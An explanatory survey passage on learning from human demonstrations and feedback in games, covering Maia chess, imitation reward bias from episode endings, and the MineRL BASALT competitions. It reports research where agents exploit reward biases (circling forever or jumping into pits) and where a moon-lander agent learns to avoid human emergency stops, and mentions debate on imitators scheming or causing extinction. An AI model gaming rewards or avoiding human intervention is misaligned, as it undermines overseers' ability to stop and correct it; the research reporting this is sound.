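The training partners also all had the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and puts only tomatoes in the pot. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The paper argues that training partners should differ in their preferences as well as in skill and conventions, even if some preferences lower the score.

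Later work chose the conventions more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that its agent, CoMeDi, was the only one in the study to score higher with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than people averaged with an expert human partner.

Varied partners work well in *Overcooked* because there are only a few sensible ways to share a small kitchen, and 32 training runs may cover most of them. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners. Thirty-two invented languages almost certainly wouldn't include English, so an agent that has to negotiate with people, as Cicero does, still needs human data.

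### Chess programs that make human mistakes

A chess program can win without following human conventions, as AlphaZero's self-play showed. But people may want a practice opponent of their own strength or a program that can predict where a student will go wrong, and a program that always finds the best move is poorly suited to either role.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program designed to match human moves at a chosen skill level. Maia Chess's *introducing maia* describes nine networks, one for each 100-point range of ratings from 1100 to 1999, each trained on 12 million games. The team also tested two engines built to win, Stockfish and Leela. Leela's best versions matched human moves more often than Stockfish did, but no version was specific to a particular skill level, because each one's predictions got steadily better or steadily worse as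 the human players' ratings rose.

In Jacob and colleagues' tests, the original Maia networks correctly predicted from 51.1% of moves by players rated about 1100 to 53.2% by those rated about 1900. However, the strongest Maia played hundreds of rating points below the people it had learned from.

Jacob and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a search like AlphaGo's, which starts with the moves to which Maia assigns high probability. The search has an effect similar to piKL's penalty, and a single setting controls how closely it follows Maia. At the best setting, accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Some settings won more than 90% of games against Maia alone and still predicted human moves better than Maia did. At the 1100 level, the best setting improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

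Strong players presumably plan ahead more than weak ones, so a program that plans can resemble them more closely. Playing to win therefore makes the program play more like a human, but only up to a point. When the search followed Maia too loosely, it predicted human moves less accurately than Maia alone.

Newer versions use one network for all levels. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, sorted into 11 groups, and its training objective includes reproducing their mistakes. In Maia-3, the rating is a point on a line. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the formula for a rating k as

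e = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, with γ = (5000 − k) ÷ 5000

Here "weak" and "strong" are two lists of 128 numbers that the network learns, and γ is a mixing weight, not a discount factor. A rating of 1500 gives a mixture of 70% weak and 30% strong. Changing k changes the style of play without further training.

*Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human chess moves. Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Chessformer* (2026) notes that transformers can also play at grandmaster strength without search if they learn from a strong engine. A transformer can therefore learn either to play like a human or to play strongly, depending on whether it learns from people's moves or an engine's.

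Models can also be adapted to predict the moves of individual players. *Matilda* notes that an early attempt to do this with Maia needed at least 5,000 games from each person, while a recent method, Maia4All, needs only about 20. *Matilda* combines a human policy with search to model how strong players and individuals differ from the average player at their level.

### Playing well without doing anything a human wouldn't

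Paul Christiano, who led the Atari research on human comparisons, has written more generally about combining strength with human-like behaviour. His Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* uses the example of a video game in which an agent should play as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't. The main attraction is safety. Arbital's *Against mimicry* points out that an agent that only does what its user would do won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would.

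Christiano starts from a method much like adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell the human from the agent and the agent learns to fool it. Suppose the human sometimes collects a star that the agent can't learn to reach. The classifier may learn that any player who collects a star is human. The agent then keeps trying to get stars and may score very little, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

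Christiano proposes that the human also adapt to the agent. The human learns which behavior lets the classifier tell them from the agent, such as collecting stars, then stops doing it and looks for another way to score well. The classifier trains on the new recordings, and the process repeats until the classifier can no longer tell the two players apart or one of them gets stuck.

Playing like a human can make an agent much weaker. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* explains that the agent can learn only what both players can do in the same way, which may be far less than either can do alone. If the human can only walk and the agent can only crawl, they share no way of moving. Christiano suggests that people could raise this limit by using other AI systems to help produce the demonstrations.

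*Against mimicry* gives an example in which copying fails completely. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them. Since the person never stacks them slowly, the robot matches human behaviour best by knocking the blocks over every time.

piKL's formula gives the same result if the human policy assigns slow stacking a probability of exactly 0. But suppose it assigns slow stacking 0.1% and failure 5%, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The robot, which can't stack quickly, then succeeds about 5% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.1. The reward makes up for an imperfect match, but the robot is now doing something that a person would hardly ever do.

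How much strength an agent loses by playing like a human also depends on whether the classifier evaluates single moves or whole games. If a chess player finds the best move 40% of the time, an agent that always plays the best move would pass a classifier that evaluates one move at a time. But the player would find 40 best moves in a row only about once in 10¹⁶ games, so the agent would have to make some mistakes to pass a classifier that evaluates whole games.

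Christiano concludes that maximising either an inferred reward or people's ratings of the agent's actions is a sensible fallback. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues against several claims that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including one of Christiano's. The paper's argument concerns systems trained to imitate people. An agent like Cicero also pursues a reward, so it trades some of the safety of pure imitation for strength, and trades more as λ gets smaller.

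## Why does it matter how and when a game ends?

An agent trained on human recordings and judgements can also learn how to play from when episodes end. Most training programs signal the end of an episode, and in many games this signal reveals much of what the player should do. The agent can then seem to have learned from people when it has mostly learned from this signal.

### What an ending gives away

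Even a constant reward can teach an agent to play without human demonstrations if episodes end at success or death. An agent that gets −1 per step tries to reach the exit of a maze quickly, while one that gets +1 per step tries to stay alive.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that staying alive can be enough for a high score in some Atari games. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that keeps the ball in play also breaks a lot of bricks. They trained agents purely on curiosity, rewarding them for reaching situations they predicted badly, and removed the end-of-episode signal so that it couldn't help. Dying then only returned an agent to the start of the game, which it could already predict well, so dying earned it little reward. The agents still learned to avoid dying, and one version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari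 games.

The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning programs, warns against testing such methods on episodes that vary in length. Its examples are the pole-balancing game from the first section and a game that ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An agent can solve either game by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a task without such a helpful ending.

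*Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022) removed the human recordings from an adversarial imitation program, in which a classifier normally rewards the agent for human-like play. Without the recordings, the classifier gave a negative reward to everything. The agent still learned several mazes, while the complete program failed. It did not learn a maze with lava, where an episode could end in success or death, because a constant negative reward favors any quick ending. Fixing the reward at a constant number didn't work in these experiments, so other details of the training must have mattered too.

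### Episodes of equal length

The developers of the imitation library strongly recommend testing these methods only on fixed-length episodes, where a constant reward can't favour one way of playing over another. By default, the library blocks training of adversarial methods and comparison-based reward models when episode length varies. Behaviour cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single state-action pairs and so can't exploit episode length.

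Christiano and colleagues took the same precaution in their research on learning from human comparisons. They wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance about what to do, so they hid lost lives and game endings from their Atari agents. The games still restarted, but for the agent each one was a single continuous episode. In the simulated robot tasks, where an episode normally stopped when the robot fell over, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

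This precaution is especially important when the reward is learned from comparisons between clips. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between two equally long clips, so the comparisons can't determine whether the reward for an ordinary step should be slightly positive or slightly negative. In a game that ends at death, that arbitrary sign could determine whether the agent tries to survive or to die.

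Fixed episode lengths also have drawbacks. Agents spend practice time on play whose result is already settled, which an ordinary ending would cut off. Dsouza adds that it is unclear what an agent should do after it reaches the goal if the episode continues. The library's developers accept varying lengths when the ending reveals very little about the task, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode stops if it falls over. They ask researchers to disclose this kind of help prominently.

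Some designers deliberately use the ending to give the agent information. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes agents that learn to reach goals safely in navigation and walking tasks, where the only warning of danger is that the episode stops when they fail. This is a reasonable way to train an agent, and it is a problem mainly when researchers credit the demonstrations with what the agent learned from the ending.

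### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

Adversarial imitation can favour long or short episodes even if nobody chooses a constant reward. The common reward −ln(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that an action came from a human, is never negative. Most programs also set the reward to 0 after the game ends. An agent that finishes the game therefore gives up all future reward, even if a human would have finished too.

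Suppose that a person takes ten steps to the exit of a maze, and an agent that follows the same path earns 0.7 per step. This is about what it gets when the classifier can't tell the two apart. The agent could also walk in circles for 0.1 per step, because the classifier is about 90% sure that no human would do that. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

leaving: 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.99 + … + 0.7 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 6.7

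circling forever: 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10

The agent therefore circles, although each step of the human path earns seven times as much as a step of circling. With γ = 0.9, leaving would be worth about 4.6 and circling 1, so the result depends on the discount factor γ, which is unrelated to the recordings.

A better classifier might reduce the reward for circling to 0, but this doesn't always remove the incentive to delay finishing. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe a game in which the expert goes from a first position to a second and then to the goal. The agent can instead return to the first position once before finishing. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the agent repeat the first step, which the classifier rewards because the expert took it. With γ = 0.99 and a perfect classifier, the direct route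 is worth 1.78 and the detour 2.44.

The alternative reward ln D has the opposite fault, because it is never positive. In the maze, the ten human-like steps would each earn about −0.7, for a return of −6.6. If there were a pit beside the entrance, jumping in might earn −2.3 and end the episode, so the agent would jump.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the play came from the expert. This reward can be positive or negative, but at the start of training it is mostly negative because the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy play. Ending the game stops these negative rewards, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

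The bias alone can improve an agent's score. In *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the episode stops if it falls. In one test, an untrained classifier returned 50% for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent earned more by staying up longer. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and did better than behaviour cloning.

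Different implementations of the same method can be biased in opposite directions. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small games in which an agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or leave early. Every step earns +1 in the first game and −1 in the second. They tried three implementations of a standard adversarial method. Two matched the expert in the first game but did worse than random in the second, while the third succeeded in the second and failed in the first. A researcher who tested the method on only one of these games could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

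### A reward for what comes after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to stop assuming that the state after the end is worth 0. Their program works as follows:

1. At the end of each finished episode, human or agent, add an extra state that the game never leaves. Researchers call this an absorbing state.
2. Mark it with an indicator set to 1, and set all the other numbers that describe the state to 0.
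3. Train the classifier on these states along with the rest of the play, so that it learns a reward for them too.

If r_end is the learned reward for being in the absorbing state, the return from the last real step becomes

reward for the last step + γ × r_end ÷ (1 − γ)

In the maze, every human recording reaches the absorbing state, so the classifier learns to associate that state with human play. Once the agent reaches it as often as people do, r_end is about 0.7. The agent then earns 0.7 per step both on the way to the exit and forever afterwards, for a return of 70. Circling still gives a return of only 10, so the agent leaves.

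The same change works in games where people stay alive. The absorbing state then appears only in the agent's play, so the classifier gives it a low reward. If the reward is ln D, the agent keeps losing points in the absorbing state, so it can no longer avoid further losses by dying.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. People gave the demonstrations with a virtual reality headset and controller. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations, but with the absorbing state it quickly learned the task.

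A much larger study supports the diagnosis. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and better agents lasted longer. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these five tasks, but only without an absorbing state, which suggests that much of its advantage had come from the bias and not from imitation. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) later found, in *LS-IQ*, that a leading imitation method still didn't treat absorbing states properly.

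The absorbing state removes the bias, but how the game ends still gives away information about the task. The agent receives a signal that the game is over, and the classifier can still learn whether human play leads there. In a maze with one exit, "reach the absorbing state quickly" fully describes the task. According to the documentation for the imitation library, the change only lets different algorithms exploit this information equally well.

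It can also fail when a game has more than one kind of ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that Kostrikov and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between reaching the goal and ending the episode in some other way. If the maze also had lava near the entrance, a player who stepped in it would enter the same absorbing state as one who left by the exit. Even if the fatal step earned only 0.1, the return would be 0.1 + 0.99 × 70 = 69.4, almost as much as the 70 for leaving by the exit. Marking death and success separately would help the agent tell them apart, but would also give it more information about the task.

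### When only the clock has run out

Designers often stop an episode at a time limit, even though the game could continue. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can learn the wrong thing if its training program treats the cutoff as a true ending.

The difficulty lies in how agents estimate the value of a state, meaning the return they can expect from there on. Like TD-Gammon, many agents adjust each estimate towards a target based on the next one. If V is the estimated value and r the reward just received, the target should be

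r, if the game has really ended

r + γ × V(next state), if the game continues or only a time limit has stopped it

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in a game that never ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, every state is worth 100. If the program stops each run after 200 steps and treats that as the end of the game, a state is worth about 87 at the start of a run but only 1 just before the time limit. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't tell these moments apart, so it learns an average that is wrong for both.

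Pardo and colleagues tested the corrected target in *Hopper*. An agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also designed a game with no final state, in which a ball pushes a cube to a goal, which then moves. Their agent trained on episodes of 50 steps, usually enough to reach one goal at most. In tests lasting 1,000 steps, it reached far more goals than an agent trained with the ordinary method. Short episodes can therefore prepare an agent for endless play if the program handles the time limit correctly.

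When the time limit is part of the game, as in a timed match, running out of time is a true ending, and the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which a player can wait for no reward or jump for 1 point into a trap that takes away 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, which an agent can learn only if it can tell how much time is left. In a timed version of *Hopper*, an agent with this information learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained it some distance but would be a poor strategy if the game continued.

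*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes distinguishing true endings from time limits as standard practice, but it isn't always obvious which kind of stop has occurred. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some training programs treat each lost life as an ending. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that this made an agent's score in *Breakout* rise much faster because it showed the agent that losing a life was bad, but warns that more open-ended games may not offer such a strong signal. *Dopamine* (2018) found that the same technique improved play in some simpler games, but notes that earlier research had found it made agents worse in others. If training treats the first lost life as the end of the game, the agent can't learn how losing a life affects the rest of the game.

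A person who stops an agent mid-run creates a similar problem. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied a simulated moon lander with an emergency stop. The agent began with a policy copied from an expert. The researchers set the extra reward for further training to 0, so the policy should have stayed the same. But when the program treated each stop as a true ending, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings fell sharply. Pronovost and colleagues instead treat a stop like a time limit and include the value of the next state in the target. To discourage the agent from behavior that leads to stops, they add an explicit penalty, which they can weigh against its other aims.

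### Playing without an end

A game with no final state avoids the bias towards long or short episodes, because an agent can neither prolong the game nor escape from it. But the agent still needs a way to compare endless sequences of rewards. Discounting is the usual choice. Another is the average reward per step:

average reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n, as n grows without limit

The two can lead to different plans. Suppose a player in an endless farming game can either gather wild food for 1 point per step, or spend 100 steps building a farm, earning nothing, and then collect 2 points per step forever.

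| Plan | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | Discounted return, γ = 0.995 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather food | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| Build a farm | 73 | 242 | 2 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent never builds the farm, although the farm would earn more than gathering in the long run. With a slightly higher γ, the agent builds it. An agent that maximises average reward would build the farm however long it took, and its designers don't have to choose a discount factor.

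But a delay that eventually ends doesn't affect the average. An agent that wasted its first million steps and then built the farm would have the same average as one that started at once. Discounting gives the agent a reason to start now, but may make it short-sighted. The average seems better for steady, repetitive play where early losses don't matter, while discounting suits play where people want results within a reasonable time. Neither determines when a task such as building a house is finished.

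Developers usually divide endless play into runs of limited length. The imitation library doesn't support endless episodes, because many of its algorithms are hard to adapt to them and much of its code for calculating rewards is written for episodes that end.

### Why a shorter horizon can give a better copy

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a discount, because the program has to assume how far ahead the player was looking. Even when the program knows the player's own discount, using a smaller one can produce a better copy of the player.

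Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in four kinds of small grid world. The expert planned with γ = 0.99, so roughly the next 100 steps mattered. Two inference methods tried to recover the expert's reward with various smaller discounts and different amounts of data. Xu and colleagues counted the squares on which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert. The discount that gave the fewest such squares was below 0.99 in all four kinds of world, for both methods and at every amount of data.

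They explain this by splitting the possible error into two parts. One comes from planning less far ahead than the expert, and it shrinks to 0 as the assumed discount approaches the true one. The other comes from inferring the reward from limited data. Their upper limit on this part contains the factor

1 ÷ (1 − γ)² × 1 ÷ √N

where N is the number of recorded pairs of state and action. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this factor by 100, so the agent would need 10,000 times as much data to bring it back down. An intermediate discount keeps the sum of the two parts smallest.

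Suppose a player turns left at a fork. If only the next few steps matter, the reward that explains the turn must be nearby, but if the next 100 matter, it could be almost anywhere on the left. Many different rewards then fit the same few moves but imply different best moves on squares the player never visited, so a program inferring the reward from the player's moves is more likely to choose a wrong one.

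Xu and colleagues also argue that a smaller discount allows fewer different policies, with only one policy possible at γ = 0. This claim is doubtful if the reward can take any value for any action. A program could then reproduce any policy at γ = 0 by giving 1 point to each move the expert made. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than this part of the theory.

The best discount was fairly high with very few recordings, because looking further ahead helped the program predict what the expert would do on nearby squares that weren't in the recordings. As the data increased, the best discount fell sharply, then gradually rose again as the risk of fitting the wrong reward shrank.

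A developer can choose a good discount without knowing the expert's. Xu and colleagues inferred a reward from 80% of the recordings with each of 20 discounts, then kept the discount that best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and it consistently gave better policies than using the true discount of 0.99.

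These grid worlds were tiny, and the program had an exact model of what every action would do, so the best discount for a large video game may behave differently. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for agents that learn to use a computer's command line by imitation. Training on more of each recording shows the agent what the teacher does later in the task, but it also increases the estimation error. The paper's theoretical guarantee improves only while the benefit of seeing those later steps outweighs the added error.

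## How can an agent learn in a game where nothing counts as winning?

An agent can compare endless runs of play by their discounted or average returns, but only if the steps earn rewards. Minecraft has no score that covers everything people do in it. A recording ends when the player logs off, so its last frame doesn't show whether they had finished. Murphy's program had a similar problem in *Color a Dinosaur*.

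An agent that learns from such recordings has to work out what each player was trying to do and how to tell when they had done it. The images on the screen often don't make this clear. Cai, Wang and colleagues (*Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, 2023) point out that the same Minecraft scenes fit many different tasks. For example, a player who walks up to a tree may want wood or may just be on the way to somewhere else.

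The difficulty largely disappears if someone chooses a goal that the game can register, such as killing the Ender Dragon. Faldor and colleagues' agents took 13 hours and 33 minutes to reach the dragon's dimension and nearly 14 more hours to kill the dragon, but they could always tell that they hadn't finished. The game can't register when an agent has achieved a goal like "build a beautiful waterfall".

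### Four tasks without a score

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested agents on tasks of this vaguer sort. Entrants received a short written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for 2022. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset used for the average human times below.

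| Task | What the player has to do | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down to it, and stop inside | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then stop where there is a good view of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
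| House | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then turn round slowly to show it | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

The agent had to end each run itself, by throwing a snowball in the 2021 version and pressing the Escape key in the 2022 version. In the waterfall task, whatever was on the screen at that moment counted as the agent's photograph, so choosing when to stop was part of the task.

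Human judges decided how well the agents had done. Each judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point, then chose the better one or called a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores. It gives each agent an estimated skill and a measure of uncertainty, and updates both after every comparison. To combine the four tasks, the organisers averaged

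(x − μ) ÷ max(σ, 1)

where x is an agent's TrueSkill score on one task, μ is the average score of all the entries and σ is their standard deviation. The 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the competition. If σ were 0.1, an agent only 0.2 above average would otherwise get 2 points instead of 0.2. The scores describe an agent's position within its group, so they can't be compared from one year to the next.

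### The winners in 2021

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report these scores for the top three teams and for a behaviour cloning agent that the organisers supplied as a baseline:

| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
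|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS came first because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task, it would have averaged about −0.05, while Obsidian and NotYourRL would each have averaged about 0.7. Shah and colleagues think another round of judging might have changed the order of the top three. No team made much progress on the house task.

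KAIROS divided each task into stages and wrote a program to switch between them. A network trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures recognised twelve kinds of scene, including caves, water and animals. The program also tracked the agent's position by adding up its movements, at about 22 centimetres per step at full walking speed. The agent learned to navigate by behaviour cloning, and people wrote most of the rest by hand. The judges also voted this agent the most human-like.

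Obsidian learned from the demonstrations alone, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning called IQ-Learn. Unlike adversarial imitation, IQ-Learn needs no classifier. It learns a single function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return that follows action a in state s. This gives the agent a policy, because it can favour actions with a high Q. It also implies a reward:

r = Q(s, a) − γ × V(next state)

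where V is the value of the next state, calculated from Q. If Q is 10, the next state is worth 9 and γ is 0.99, the action itself must have earned 10 − 8.91 = 1.09.

The team NotYourRL planned to combine demonstrations with a reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues had done for Atari games. They had no time to collect human comparisons, so a program generated them using fixed rules that ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted over 80% of these preferences correctly in all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent's play. The team left the reward model out and entered an agent that had learned only by imitation.

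The high accuracy is not very impressive, because a model could predict most of these preferences by recognising clumsy movement, even if it couldn't tell whether there was a waterfall. The team also suspected that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. Real human judgements would probably have helped. The rules allowed ten hours of live human feedback during the final retraining, but none of the top teams used it, so the 2021 results provide little evidence about how well such feedback works.

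### Learning when to stop

Stopping is hard to learn from demonstrations because each demonstration contains at most one example of it. A 60-second search for a cave has 1,200 steps, so an agent that never stops can still match the person's actions on 99.9% of them. According to AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the 2021 dataset had only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, and some were longer than the agent's time limit.

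Even a small tendency to stop at the wrong time does a lot of damage. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of stopping at each step outside a cave, and the cave is 1,200 steps away. Its chance of getting there without stopping is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. Unlike a wrong turn, ending the run can't be undone. In the theory of how errors build up, this is the unfavourable case, where one wrong action can ruin everything that follows.

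Obsidian's agent did tend to stop too early, so the team let it end a run only when it gave stopping a probability above a threshold. A threshold of 1% would fully fix the problem for the agent in the example. But a threshold can also be too high, because people don't all stop at the same moment. If they stop one second after entering a cave on average, even an agent that copied them perfectly would give stopping a probability of only about 5% at each step inside. With a threshold of 50%, it would stay in the cave until time ran out.

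Obsidian's network also had a memory of earlier steps. In the waterfall task, this helped the agent learn to stay nearby and stop after pouring out the water, instead of walking away. Shah and colleagues describe this as an important difference between success and failure.

KAIROS could not get its agent to learn the ending of the cave task from the data, so the team wrote a script that took out the snowball and threw it whenever the scene classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave. The classifier only had to recognise a cave, rather than predict when a person would stop, and the team could collect thousands of labelled pictures for that.

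The script didn't make KAIROS good at the cave task. KAIROS scored almost the same as the baseline, perhaps because the agent rarely reached a cave or because the classifier made mistakes. A similar script would be much harder to write for the house task, because a picture of the finished house doesn't show whether the agent damaged the village while building it.

### A better start in 2022

Entrants in 2022 could build on VPT, a model already able to move around Minecraft, and had thousands of new demonstrations. The new baseline was VPT trained further on these recordings by behaviour cloning. The organisers also had the judges compare the entries with two expert players and an agent that acted at random.

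| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

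On this scale, GoUp scored about 40% of the way from the baseline to the average of the two people. Like KAIROS the year before, it relied heavily on human knowledge. The team noticed that every task involves walking around, finding a target and then doing something there. GoUp used VPT to walk, networks trained on labelled pictures to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and scripts for much of the rest. To build a house, it ran hand-written sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors.

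UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most like its own and copied what the person did next. It searched again after 128 steps, or earlier if the two situations had become too different. The voggite team improved ordinary cloning by giving rare actions more weight, and wrote rules for actions that mark a new stage. For example, after pouring out the water, the agent should start climbing down to find a good view.

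Two teams, KABasalt and a returning KAIROS, worked on learning from human comparisons. Both finished slightly below the baseline, although the competition's advisers gave them research prizes. Entries that used hand-written knowledge won in both years of the competition, which was meant to encourage learning from human feedback. These results are weak evidence against the feedback methods, because teams had only four days on a single graphics processor for the final retraining on all four tasks. KABasalt also spent much of its effort getting existing software to work with VPT.

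The agents still finished the tasks less well than people did. The judges answered detailed questions in addition to choosing a winner. From these answers, Milani and colleagues found that GoUp made waterfalls about as reliably as people did but chose worse locations and took worse photographs. In the cave task, it often reached places where caves were likely but had trouble finding a cave, possibly because its cave detector was poor.

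### What a person's stopping point shows

The BEDD dataset contains 361 hours of demonstrations, including more than 5,000 demonstrations of the cave task. Milani and colleagues counted a demonstration as successful if the player ended it manually instead of dying or running out of time. By this measure, people succeeded 95% of the time.

Counting a recording as a success when the player ends it with Escape is convenient but not always right. One cave recording counts as a success even though it ends in under two seconds, probably because the player pressed Escape by mistake. In 67 others, the player found a cave, explored it, left and went looking for more. Another player finished a waterfall and stared at it for three minutes until time ran out. An agent also has to learn that the same key can close the inventory or end the episode.

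Milani and colleagues think these odd recordings are too rare to affect training, since they make up less than 1% of the dataset. This seems reasonable for learning to walk or build, but the recordings could have more effect on learning when to stop. A player who stops promptly may contribute only a few frames from inside a cave, while one who keeps exploring may contribute thousands, all of which show the player carrying on.

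This problem affects a judge's verdict less, because the judge looks at what the player achieved. But the verdict comes too late to help the agent stop, unless a reward model learns to predict it during play. Verdicts are also expensive to collect: the 3,049 usable comparisons from 2022 cost $14,849, or almost $5 each, while the labour for each of Christiano and colleagues' comparisons of short Atari clips would have cost less than a cent.

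Many of these verdicts were also uninformative because they were draws (28% to 44%, depending on the task). The draw rate in 2021 was 80%, although the competition used different judges that year. Narrower questions can help, but each measures only part of an agent's performance. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on every question except which player harmed the village least, since an agent that achieves nothing is unlikely to do much damage.

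### Treating every recording as a success

An agent can also learn from recordings without anyone deciding what the players wanted. Hindsight relabelling uses a later part of a recording as the goal for the earlier part, so every recording shows how to achieve something. For example, if a player sets out for a village and ends up in a swamp, the recording still shows how to reach the swamp.

The simplest version is behaviour cloning with the goal as an extra input. For a frame s, the action a that the player took there, and a later frame g from the same recording, the loss is

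loss = −ln π(a | s, g)

After training, a user gives the agent a new picture as g, and the agent does what a player trying to reach the scene in that picture would probably do.

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) applies hindsight to videos that don't show which buttons the player pressed. Pantograph is a robotics company, and its model, Pan, has 4 billion parameters. Alex, one of the founders, wrote in an online discussion that the company trained it on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT. The method works as follows:

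1. Take a frame from a video and use a later frame as the goal.
2. Train a network to estimate V(s, g), which is roughly the probability that the player will reach the goal frame g from the current situation s.
3. Train it to predict the next frame on the way to that goal as well.
4. Use a smaller set of recordings that include the players' actions to turn this knowledge into an agent that can play.

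Learning to predict V and the next frame doesn't require knowing which buttons the player pressed, so most of the learning can use ordinary videos. A good estimate of V also makes it much easier to choose actions. Suppose the goal is a picture of a finished wall, and V is 20%. If turning towards the wall would raise V to 30% and walking away would lower it to 5%, the agent should turn. It doesn't have to plan the whole construction, because V already reflects what is likely to happen later.

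The probability of reaching a goal depends on the player as well as the situation. An expert facing a monster is more likely to survive than a beginner, so Pantograph has the model infer from the video how skilled the player is and how they tend to behave.

Bad play is still bad after hindsight relabelling, though. If someone gets lost and takes ten minutes to find a village, the whole detour becomes an example of how to reach it. A policy that only copies actions may learn the detour, but an agent that also estimates V can compare the steps and favour those that make success more likely.

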